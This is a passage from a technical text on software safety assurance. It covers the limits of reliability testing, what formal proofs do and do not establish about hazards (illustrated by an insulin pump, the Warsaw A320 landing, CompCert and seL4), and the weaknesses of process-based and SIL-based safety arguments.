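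Diversity is a claim about the product, and it can bear directly on the failure rate. Treat the requirement as a probability per mission, and suppose that a premature launch occurs only if both handlers fail. Write A and B for the two failures. The probability of a premature launch is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If the failures are independent, the second factor is P(B), and each handler needs a failure probability of only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, because the square of that is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Two moderately reliable handlers would therefore together meet a requirement that neither could meet alone.

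The result depends heavily on the handlers failing independently. If each handler still fails with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the other also fails in 1 per cent of those cases, the probability of a premature launch rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 70 times the limit. Habli and colleagues therefore stress that the argument needs a further goal, Goal 4, in addition to one for each handler. Without support for Goal 4, having two components would not have the required effect on the failure rate.

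Engineers have good reasons to assume that hardware in separate enclosures with separate power supplies fails independently. Programmers, however, may make similar mistakes even when they work apart. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* discusses an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

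Two diverse versions that sometimes fail together may still be safer than one, but multiplying their failure probabilities requires further evidence. Testing the handlers separately will not provide that evidence, and a test of both together has to be long enough to reveal very rare joint failures.

Habli and colleagues support the argument about a single handler with testing and an analysis of the handler's states. These give reasons to believe that the handler behaves as required, but they don't make it fail less often. The developer still has to explain why those reasons are strong enough for the numerical target.

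### How long a test would have to run

Testers can try to measure the failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli of NASA model software as receiving a stream of inputs, each with the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. The probability of handling *n* inputs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the software receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of running for *t* hours without a failure is very close to e^(−*rt*), where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

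Now suppose that a system runs for *t* hours without failing, and the developer wants to claim that its failure rate is below *r*. A system with a rate of *r* or more would pass this test with a probability of at most e^(−*rt*). To make the claim with confidence 1 − *a*, the tester has to keep that probability down to *a*:

e^(−*rt*) ≤ *a*, and therefore *t* ≥ ln(1/*a*) / *r*.

For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between failures at the target rate. The table gives the test time for one copy of the system running continuously with no failures.

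| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours of testing | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate rates of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, which fits the first two rows. The last row matches the target associated with the most critical aircraft software.

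Another figure often cited is 114,155 years, which comes from a table by Butler and Finelli. Their system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. That is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the rate in the last row above, and gives an average time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. They assume that ten copies run at once, which reduces the expected wait for the first failure to 10⁹ hours, or 114,155 years.

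Habli and colleagues also give 114,155 years as the time needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figures match because the stricter target and the ten copies cancel out. One copy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would run for 114,155 years on average before failing, but a failure-free test of that length would give only 63 per cent confidence that the rate was below 10⁻⁹. For 95 per cent confidence, the test would have to be longer by a factor of ln 20, or about 3, which gives 342,000 years.

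Running more copies divides the time by the number of copies, but ten thousand copies would still need 34 years to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁹. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use, that testers recognise every failure, and that no failures occur. A single failure would lengthen the test, and correcting the program would create a new version whose failure rate nobody had measured.

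Some engineers hoped to save time by recording how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolating the trend to predict the final version's rate. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six stages of correction. Even if each program's trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

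Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely and that testers can exercise quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would shrink from over a million years to 16 days, for the same target. They doubt that this helps with real-time systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Testing is more promising for an emergency shut-off. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure.

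The same calculation applies to the missile. Testers could show that one interlock handler meets the relaxed figure of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with about 21,000 failure-free trials. They would need about 150 million failure-free trials to show directly that the two handlers together meet 2 × 10⁻⁸, and could avoid this only with a separate argument that the handlers fail independently.

Testing can support a numerical product claim when the target is modest or the trials are quick. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and Ashmore warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For the most demanding targets, where measurement is infeasible, standards rely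 on integrity levels and their associated development methods.

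## Formal verification: what a proof says about a hazard

No practical amount of testing can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. In formal verification, engineers instead describe a system in a mathematical language, write down a property it should have, and use software to prove that the property holds in every case the description allows. Such a proof looks like ideal evidence for a product argument, because "free of hazard H" is also a claim about every case.

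The two main methods are model checking and theorem proving. A model checker explores every state a model can reach. If the property fails, the checker can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) checked a model of a mail robot that serves eight offices and runs on a battery of 20 units. Even this small model has 643,972 states, and each check took about 40 seconds. Larger models can have too many states to explore.

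With a theorem prover, engineers build a proof from general rules, often with automated help, and the software checks each step. A proof can cover infinitely many states at once. Yan and colleagues used a theorem prover for the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle because the model contains real numbers that their model checker could not handle.

With either method, the result has the same form:

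Model M satisfies property P under assumptions A.

This is a statement about a model. Applying it to a machine and a hazard takes further reasoning.

### Proving a dose limit

A simplified insulin pump controller, for example, keeps a running total, T, of the insulin it has commanded, starting from zero. When a request arrives for a dose of d units, where d is zero or more, the controller permits the dose and adds d to T if T + d ≤ 10. Otherwise it refuses the dose and leaves T unchanged.

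The property to prove is that T never exceeds 10. Requests can arrive in any number and any size, so nobody could test every sequence. A proof by induction covers them all in two steps:

1. At the start T is 0, which is no more than 10.
2. Suppose that T is no more than 10 before a request. If the controller permits the dose, the new total is T + d, which the controller has just found to be no more than 10. If it refuses, the total stays the same. In both cases T is no more than 10 after the request.

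The second step carries the property from each request to the next, so T ≤ 10 after any number of requests.

Suppose the motor delivers 20 per cent more than the controller commands. The patient requests 4 units and then 6. The controller permits both, so T reaches 10, but the patient receives 4.8 + 7.2 = 12 units. If the hazard is a delivery of more than 10 units, it has occurred. The theorem is still true, because T is a number in the controller's memory and it never exceeded 10.

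An engineer could add the motor to the model. Let D be the insulin delivered, and assume that the motor delivers at most 1.2 times the commanded amount, so D ≤ 1.2T. A controller that limits T to 8.3 units then keeps D below 10. The new theorem is an improvement because it bounds the insulin that reaches the patient, but it depends on the figure of 1.2, which only measurements of real motors, including worn ones, can support.

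### Four premises

An argument from a theorem to the claim that a system is free of hazard H needs four premises:

1. The property captures the hazard, so H cannot occur while P holds.
2. The assumptions hold in use.
3. The model matches the running system in every respect that affects P.
4. The tool is sound, meaning that it never reports a proof where none exists.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows deductively. A sound tool guarantees that M satisfies P under A. If the assumptions hold and the system behaves like M, the system has property P, which excludes H. However, the support for the premises is largely inductive.

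The pump could violate any of them. Suppose the controller resets T to zero at midnight. T still never exceeds 10, but the patient could receive 10 units at 11:55 p.m. and another 10 at 12:05 a.m. The property would then not rule out the hazard of too much insulin in a short time.

The proof also assumes that no request is negative. If a fault produced a request for −5 units when T was 10, the controller would reduce T to 5. The patient would still have received 10 units, because the motor cannot withdraw insulin, and the controller could then permit 5 more, for a total of 15.

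The third premise would fail if the program stored T as a whole number and rounded each dose down before adding it. The controller would then count each dose of 0.9 units as zero and permit any number of such doses. The fourth premise would fail if the prover crashed and the engineers' software recorded the crash as a success.

An inaccurate motor can make either of the first two premises false. If an engineer treats "T ≤ 10" as the whole property, the property fails to capture the hazard. If the engineer adds the assumption that the motor delivers exactly what the controller commands, the hazard is captured but the assumption is false. Which premise fails matters less than whether the argument mentions the motor, so that somebody can ask for evidence about it.

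Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) emphasise the third premise in *ACCESS*. They argue that proving properties of a model is never enough to assure a system, because engineers also need a validation argument that links the model to the actual software and hardware. The fourth premise concerns how the evidence is produced, so support for it usually comes from process or confidence arguments.

### The Warsaw landing

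The first premise can fail even when software does what its designers specified. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew expected a crosswind and banked the aircraft slightly, so the right wheels touched the runway first. The wind had shifted to a tailwind, and the aircraft was moving fast.

After landing, an A320 slows down partly by reversing its engines' thrust and raising spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Either action could be disastrous in the air, so the designers made the aircraft's systems block both until they detected signs of a landing. Reverse thrust required weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers required either about 6.3 tonnes on each leg or a wheel speed above 72 knots.

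At Warsaw, the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right. The wheels slid on the water and were slow to spin up. For those nine seconds neither condition held, so the pilots could not use the spoilers or reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Write C for the condition that the systems tested and G for "the aircraft is on the ground". The designers needed two properties:

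- if C then G, so that the spoilers never rise in flight
- if G then C, so that they are available after every landing

The logic protected well against the first danger, but the second property was false during the Warsaw landing. A proof that the spoilers rise only when C holds would have succeeded both before and after the accident. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause and design features that limited the use of the braking systems as an additional cause.

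### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how often such premises fail in practice in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and its developers had proved that the copies stay consistent. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code, ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and simulated disk errors, and found 16 bugs.

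| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood |
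| Protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

Most of the shim layer bugs violated the second premise, because the verified code relied on behaviour that the network, the disk or the code around them did not provide. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. In one, code generated from a verified source ran out of memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so the model did not match the running system.

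The specification bugs concern the first premise. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they understood the consistency property differently, but they added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. A user who assumed the stronger property, which includes protection against duplicates, would have relied on something unproved.

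Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also sorted 555 bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

Comparing proportions is not much better. Protocol bugs made up 2 per cent of the 555 reports. At that rate, a set of 16 bugs would include no protocol bugs about 70 per cent of the time, even if verification had no effect. A fairer comparison might use only the parts that most resemble the prototypes: communication, recovery, logging and protocols. There, 12 of 58 reports concerned protocols, and a set of 11 bugs would include none about 8 per cent of the time. The long and unsuccessful search is better evidence that the proofs worked than either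 calculation.

In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that formally verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. A developer with a fixed budget wants to know which technique would produce the most reliable software, and the study was not designed to answer that.

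#### Compilers

In a larger study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They built a generator called Csmith that writes random C programs, each with a single correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

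Comparing compilers' outputs would miss a mistake that every compiler made. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had often failed on the same inputs, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number within an instruction. They also found a handful of crashes.

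Csmith found no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert after about six years of processor time, although it found bugs in those stages of every other compiler tested. Csmith was designed to target those stages, so this is strong evidence that the proofs had prevented bugs there. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part to cover some of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find cases where the version under development produced wrong code.

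Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later returned to testing CompCert. He noted that anyone who wants confidence in the compiler must either check details such as its formal descriptions of C and the x86 processor, or use another method, such as comparing its output with other compilers' output.

#### An operating system kernel

The longest record comes from seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users must still take on trust, including:

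- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others
- correct hardware, and correct management of its caches and address translation
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the good behaviour of any device that can write directly to memory

A further assumption, needed only for the proof that secrets do not leak, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers know this is false, since the model leaves out timing, and they limit their conclusion to the channels it includes.

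The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since added an automatic check, available on supported processors with suitable settings, that the compiled program matches the C code. With that check, a compiler bug like those Yang and colleagues found would no longer undermine the proof unnoticed.

seL4 reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. A functional correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so a mistake in the specification itself would not count. The developers therefore also test the verified code, to confirm that the kernel does what they intended.

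### Turning proofs into arguments

Engineers traditionally cite a proof's result as a solution in the safety case's GSN diagram. They do the proof separately, so after a design change the diagram may still refer to a proof about the old model. Recent tools for robotics rerun the checks and update the argument.

Yan and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement from the safety case using a template with blanks for events, time limits or probabilities.
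2. Software converts the completed template into a formal property.
3. A model checker or theorem prover checks the property against a model in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software with a precise mathematical meaning.
4. Software places the result, whether pass or fail, beneath the relevant claim and removes any older result.

Engineers still carry out part of the last step by hand when the result comes from the theorem prover.

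Yan and colleagues estimate that the rewriting takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement. It replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal property by hand and a minute or two of updating the safety case, so the first round saves little time, if any. The benefit comes when the design changes, because engineers can reuse the completed templates. The team tried the method on four robots with 12 properties in total, and acknowledges that these examples are smaller than industrial systems.

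#### A painting robot

One of the four robots uses high voltage to charge paint particles. A spark could ignite them, so one requirement is that the controller set the target voltage to zero when its 24-volt supply is switched off. The engineer enters the two events in a template, which then states that when the supply goes off, a target of zero "shall also be seen".

The formal property is weaker than this wording suggests. It requires that after the supply goes off, the controller produces no other event before it sets the target to zero. A controller that froze when the supply went off would leave the old target in place but still pass, because the check compares sequences of events and the frozen controller would produce no forbidden sequence. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that properties of this type do not require the second event to happen, and they plan to add stronger checks. A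 separate check that the controller cannot get stuck would catch some of these failures, but it is not among the four properties for the painting robot.

A reviewer who read only the requirement and the word "true" beside it would probably conclude that the voltage target always falls to zero. The first premise therefore includes the claim that the formal property means what the engineer thinks it means.

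#### A nuclear inspection robot

The same difficulty arises in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), where a robot patrols a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. At a warning level the robot should slow down in Caution mode, and at a critical level it should stop and wait for retrieval. Whenever an engineer saves a changed property, the PRISM2GSN plug-in reruns the PRISM model checker and generates a new GSN argument from the results.

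Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula requires only that the robot is certain, at some point, to be in Caution mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot could ignore several warnings, respond to a later one and still satisfy the formula, while a correct robot that never met any radiation would fail it. Another check, done with a different tool, links each radiation reading to a speed command, so the robot's safety does not depend on this formula alone. But PRISM2GSN would insert the result into the argument without detecting that the formula does not match its description.

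The top goal of the generated argument is that the robot's model satisfies the set of properties. Each property has its own goal beneath it, with the formula as context and the result as the solution. An engineer still has to write the argument from these properties to the absence of a hazard, including why it is safe for the robot to stop where the radiation is highest.

#### What the tools check

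The table shows how far the tools of Yan and colleagues and Abeywickrama and colleagues support each premise.

| Premise | Automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| The property captures the hazard | Converting a completed template into a formal property | Choosing the requirement, and confirming that the formal property expresses it and excludes the hazard |
| The assumptions hold in use | Nothing yet; monitoring during operation is planned | Identifying the assumptions, recording them in the argument and checking them |
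| The model matches the running system | Translating the RoboChart model into the languages of the checkers | Showing that the real software and hardware behave like the model |
| The tool is sound | Step-by-step checking of proofs, in the theorem prover only | Justifying trust in the model checkers and in the software that translates properties and results |

The tools keep the theorem up to date and connected to the right claim, which removes one common source of error, but they do not establish any of the four premises on their own. Wei and colleagues also check the argument's logic by translating the safety case into the language of a theorem prover. This can expose a faulty inference, but not a false premise about a motor or a runway.

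Automation also adds to the software that people have to trust. Yan and colleagues tested their property generator against properties that experts had written by hand for earlier studies. In every case, the generated and handwritten versions either both passed or both failed. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a model can satisfy two properties that mean different things. For example, a controller that sets its voltage target to zero would pass both the weak property for the painting robot and a stronger one that required the target to fall.

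## Process arguments: claims about how the system was developed

"The development process of the insulin pump complies with IEC 61508" is a claim about people and documents, and an author can use it in two ways. The author can substitute evidence of good development for a failure rate that nobody can measure, and conclude that the pump rarely fails. Alternatively, the author can rely on tests to show that the pump is safe, and use facts about the development only to show that the test results are trustworthy. Most criticism of process arguments concerns the first use.

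### Good development instead of a measured failure rate

IEC 61508 links each safety integrity level (SIL) to a range of failure rates and a set of recommended development methods. For SIL 4, the range is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) gives the same limits for all four levels. Habli and colleagues print the per-demand limits in reverse order, with SIL 4 above 10⁻⁴ and no higher than 10⁻⁵.

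A developer who has used the methods for SIL 4 can therefore claim the SIL 4 failure rate, even if nobody has tested the software for long enough to measure it. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, does not allow this. Habli and colleagues quote its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so safety engineers cannot use software levels in their calculations the way they use hardware failure rates.

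Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" between the failure rate a safety function needs and the assurance that a good process provides. A well-run process gives reasons to trust outputs such as reviews and test reports, but those outputs may have little to do with the safety function. For example, a team could test the pump's display thoroughly but barely test the dose calculation.

Even good evidence about the dose calculation would support confidence in the calculation rather than a failure rate. Confidence concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what assessors know, while a failure rate describes aleatory uncertainty, the element of chance in whether the pump fails on its next dose. There is no accepted rule for converting high confidence into a figure such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

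The gap causes practical trouble when engineers responsible for a whole system give the software a numerical target and later ask whether it meets the target. The software engineers can usually reply only that they followed the process for that level. Habli and colleagues want to fill the gap with a product argument that gives evidence for each safety requirement, with a degree of assurance that matches the target. This makes the reasoning visible, but someone still has to judge how much assurance a target of 10⁻⁸ requires, and Habli and colleagues accept that such judgements are subjective.

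A contributor to the SCSC Newsletter objects that the link between recommended techniques and failure rates has no technical basis and could be demonstrated only on average. The contributor also points out that developers get no credit for building two diverse shutdown subsystems, because the software in both must still meet the overall SIL's requirements. In the missile example, by contrast, diversity greatly relaxed the target for each interlock handler, provided the handlers failed independently.

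### Whether stricter processes lead to fewer faults

If the substitution is sound, software developed to higher safety integrity levels (SILs) should fail less often. McDermid (2001) looked for evidence of this and found the assumption at best questionable, while accepting that the assessment was not conclusive. Habli and colleagues also quote a 2000 paper by Redmill, who describes the choice of methods for each SIL as a set of value judgements. Redmill argues that a team can follow the methods carefully without achieving the SIL. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill adds that standards derive the levels differently and that none explains the concept satisfactorily.

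The most direct comparison comes from static analysis, which examines code without running it. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reports on British analyses of aircraft software, including flight controls, engine controls and warning systems. DO-178B requires developers of level A software, but not level B, to show that their tests exercise the individual conditions within each decision. The analysts nevertheless found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. At both levels, they also found surprising amounts of dead code, which serves no purpose in the running program.

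This is useful evidence against a large difference between levels A and B, but German does not say how much code the analysts examined at each level, so a moderate difference could have escaped notice. Only about 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications, and an anomaly in the code does not necessarily cause a failure in flight. Thomas cites an earlier report of the work, by German and Mooney, and concludes that "Higher SIL practices did not affect the defect rates". That goes too far, because the comparison covers two neighbouring levels of a different standard and does not include software developed with much less rigour.

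The programming language made a much larger difference than the level. On average, the analysts found 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines in C, 25 in Ada, and 4 in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for static analysis. SPARK developers run many similar checks as they work, so a later analysis would find fewer anomalies, and the projects probably differed in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that a specific method can matter even where a higher level makes no visible difference.

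Comparisons between studies are less reliable because researchers count faults differently. According to Ladkin (2005), four specialists agreed that good practice achieves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered software. That is well below even the SPARK average, most likely because German's analysts counted many oddities that others would not call defects.

Thomas also argues that integrity levels damage safety because they give developers targets that nobody can verify, so developers concentrate on satisfying the standard. According to Thomas, the methods that do reduce defects also save money, so there is no reason to reserve them for the highest levels. Thomas would accept only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence that a system meets a safety requirement, unless the main parties explicitly agreed to something weaker and settled who would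 be liable for an accident.

#### More confidence or fewer faults

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) conclude in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that reductions in faults or failures are the wrong measure of an assurance standard. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software. The extra work at that level might mean that the software has fewer faults, or it might make assessors more confident in the same claim about faults. Assurance work can find faults, but nobody expects it to, because a fault discovered at that stage would cast serious doubt on the earlier development.

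On this view, German's result does little to weaken the case for DO-178B. But well-founded confidence must eventually match outcomes. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent confident that each level A program is free of serious faults and 90 per cent confident about each level B program. If both figures are accurate, about one in a hundred level A programs and one in ten level B programs will have such faults. Checking this would require many programs and a reliable way to find the faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose an experimental test of their theory.

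### The case for process evidence

It makes sense to examine how software was developed, because its faults originate in mistakes made during development and tests before release cannot measure the most demanding failure rates. Some methods also remove whole classes of fault. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give sound static analysis as an example in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They add that engineers usually know little about how much a method contributes on average, and generally nothing about its contribution to a particular system.

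Operating records offer the best chance of closing that gap. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) used manufacturers' data and deployment statistics to estimate how long SIL 4 railway equipment had been in service. The estimates were 300 million hours for onboard train control units and 410 million for four types of interlocking, which prevents signals from allowing conflicting train movements. Short found no accidents caused by unsafe failures of such equipment.

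Short then treated the count of zero as one accident in 710 million hours, which gives an upper limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. As with a failure-free test, the confidence in this limit is only 63 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, the limit would be about three times higher.

The SIL 4 target concerns unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident and never become public. Short estimated their number from incidents in which trains passed signals at danger. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, about 200 such incidents a year could have caused an accident, and four accidents occurred in that period, or about one for every 500 incidents. Short assumed between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and obtained a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the range for SIL 2.

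This result does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2 equipment, because the calculation assumes an accident that never happened and omits a great deal of equipment for which Short had no data. Adding cautious guesses for some of the missing equipment lowers the rate to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 range. The record is compatible with the SIL 4 target but too short to confirm it.

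The US nuclear industry has made a bolder claim. *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed that plants which develop software to objectives drawn mainly from IEC 61508 should be able to stop treating software common cause failure, in which one defect disables several units, as a possibility in their safety analysis. The draft cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) on controllers certified to SIL 3, which found no such failures in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation. *Risk informed design* (Gibson, 2022) gives EPRI's later figure as over 2 billion hours.

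If 1.6 billion hours without failure came from one product in similar use, they would support a failure rate below 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, far better than SIL 3 requires. However, the total combines several products. A controller failing on its own would also not count as a common cause failure, and a controller that ran alone could not have failed together with another. Finally, the record covers platforms, the general software supplied with a controller, but NEI extends the conclusion to application software written for a particular plant.

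Others questioned the claim too. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published an action item for NEI to check whether EPRI's report shows that no common cause failure occurred, or to explain how investigators had determined this. The firm Nuclear Automation Engineering objected that NEI had wrongly applied the operating history to nuclear systems, and that the design process alone is not enough reason to dismiss such failures.

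Both records show that software from rigorous processes can run for a very long time without a known disaster. Neither includes similar equipment developed less rigorously, so they cannot show how much the extra rigour contributed.

### Process claims that support other evidence

A process claim is easier to support when it is meant to show that a piece of evidence was produced properly. Habli and colleagues return to the example of the missile's interlock handler. The evidence there includes black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs without using knowledge of the code. A report that every test passed has little value if the testers did not understand the requirements or tested an old version of the program.

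In the diagram, Habli and colleagues attach the testing claims to the test results as an "away goal", a goal whose supporting argument is elsewhere in the safety case. That argument has three branches.

| Process claim | Support | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The testing team is competent | The team's qualifications, and its independence from the designers | Testers may miss wrong outputs or share the designers' misunderstandings |
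| The team creates, runs and analyses test cases systematically | The test cases cover all defined safety requirements, and the team ran them on the final code and the target hardware | The team may have missed a requirement or tested the wrong version |
| The testing is traceable | A separate argument about configuration management, the control of versions and records | Nobody may be able to tell which result belongs to which requirement |

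None of these claims implies that the handler is safe, because a competent, independent team might run the tests and find that it fails. The claims affect how far a reader should believe the test report, which in turn supports the claim about the handler. The word "defined" in the table also matters, because a systematic team will test every requirement on the list but may never notice that one is missing.

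The handler's other evidence is a mathematical analysis of its states. For this analysis, the process argument would cover the analysts' competence and their ability to show that the model corresponds to the running software. Habli and colleagues base the rigour of each activity on the product argument. If a claim depends heavily on the black-box tests, the developers must justify the testing in more detail. Under a prescriptive standard, the integrity level would determine the methods, however much the argument relied on each result.

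#### Bought-in components

The buyer of a ready-made component often knows little about how its makers worked. Ye's argument pattern for such components is therefore based on the buyer's own selection process, which ends with an evaluation of the candidates.

Evaluation is difficult if the supplier will not share its records. Budden, in *Decision Point* (2003), advises aircraft software developers to ask for test scripts, requirements, coverage data, source code and problem reports. A component that passed certification in one aircraft may not pass in another, because how the new system uses it matters more than its history.

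If the records are missing or weak, Budden suggests that the buyer could test or reverse-engineer the component, restrict its functions, or isolate it with hardware or a software wrapper. Restriction and isolation change what the component can do to the rest of the system, so they belong in a product argument. A careful selection process shows only that the buyer chose sensibly from the available products, which may all have been unsuitable. Thomas wants any organisation that selects a component without proof or statistical evidence to be strictly liable for accidents the component causes.

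### Generating process arguments from process models

A detailed process argument needs a claim for every task, document, tool and person, which makes it repetitive to write. Many companies already describe their development in a process model, and researchers have used such models to produce the arguments. Gallina, in *A Model-driven Safety Certification Method for Process Compliance*, sets out three steps:

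1. A process engineer models the development in SPEM 2.0, a standard language for describing processes. Each task has associated roles, work products, tools and guidance.
2. A program converts the model into a GSN argument.
3. A safety expert checks and completes the argument. If information is missing or wrong, the engineer corrects the model and repeats the conversion.

For each task, the conversion creates the goal "The task has been carried out", with the relevant standard as context. Four strategies divide this goal into claims that each role is certified, each work product is available, each tool is qualified, and the team has followed each piece of guidance. The certificates, documents and qualification records become the solutions.

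Gallina applies the rules by hand to hazard identification under ISO 26262. The work product is a completed template for failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow. The resulting argument includes a goal that this document is available, but no goal that its contents are correct. If the insulin pump's engineers had left hyperglycaemia out of their analysis, the generated argument would be the same. Gallina anticipates that the result may at first disappoint a safety expert and presents it as a starting point.

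#### Detecting missing evidence

An argument generated from a process model will also reproduce any gap in the model. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, therefore check the model before generating the argument. Their software extracts the requirements for each element, such as the skills a role requires, and compares them with the evidence in the model. It lists any requirement without matching evidence and recommends what to add. The engineers then add the evidence or explain its absence, and rerun the check.

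Ul Muram and colleagues tried their checking tool on a model of the development plan for software that controls a satellite's orientation and orbit. The tool found no evidence in the model that one engineer had a university degree or experience with Linux, Matlab or Satsim. It also found no evidence that the development team leader had any of the required skills. The space standard did not list the skills each role needs, so the researchers took the software designer's skills from a railway standard and the rest from industrial requirements.

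After the engineers corrected the model, the check found no further gaps. Ul Muram and colleagues describe the generated arguments as free of this fallacy, but this holds only for the listed requirements. The published algorithm checks for an exact match between a requirement and an entry in the model. It cannot detect a needed skill that is missing from the requirements, or determine whether a certificate proves competence.

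#### From a single result to the process behind it

In *Using Process Models in System Assurance*, Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly generate arguments about how the developers obtained a particular piece of evidence. Their example is a formal check that a system model has a required security property. The process model divides the check into two activities, translating the system model into another language and checking the translation, each with its own tool. The developers had tested both tools and checked the translated specification for consistency.

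In a reusable argument pattern, an activity is trustworthy if its participants, inputs, techniques, outputs and sub-activities are trustworthy. A separate "weaving model" links each blank in the pattern to the part of the process model that fills it. A program then builds the argument, and engineers can search it for goals that still lack support.

How much an engineer must trust each element depends on its role in the process. If somebody manually reviews the translated specification, for example, the translation tool needs less justification. Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly want reviewers to spend their time on such judgements, and on the pattern and the weaving model, which engineers can reuse once they have checked them. None of the three papers measures how much time these methods save or whether they produce better arguments.

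### A channel that may be perfect
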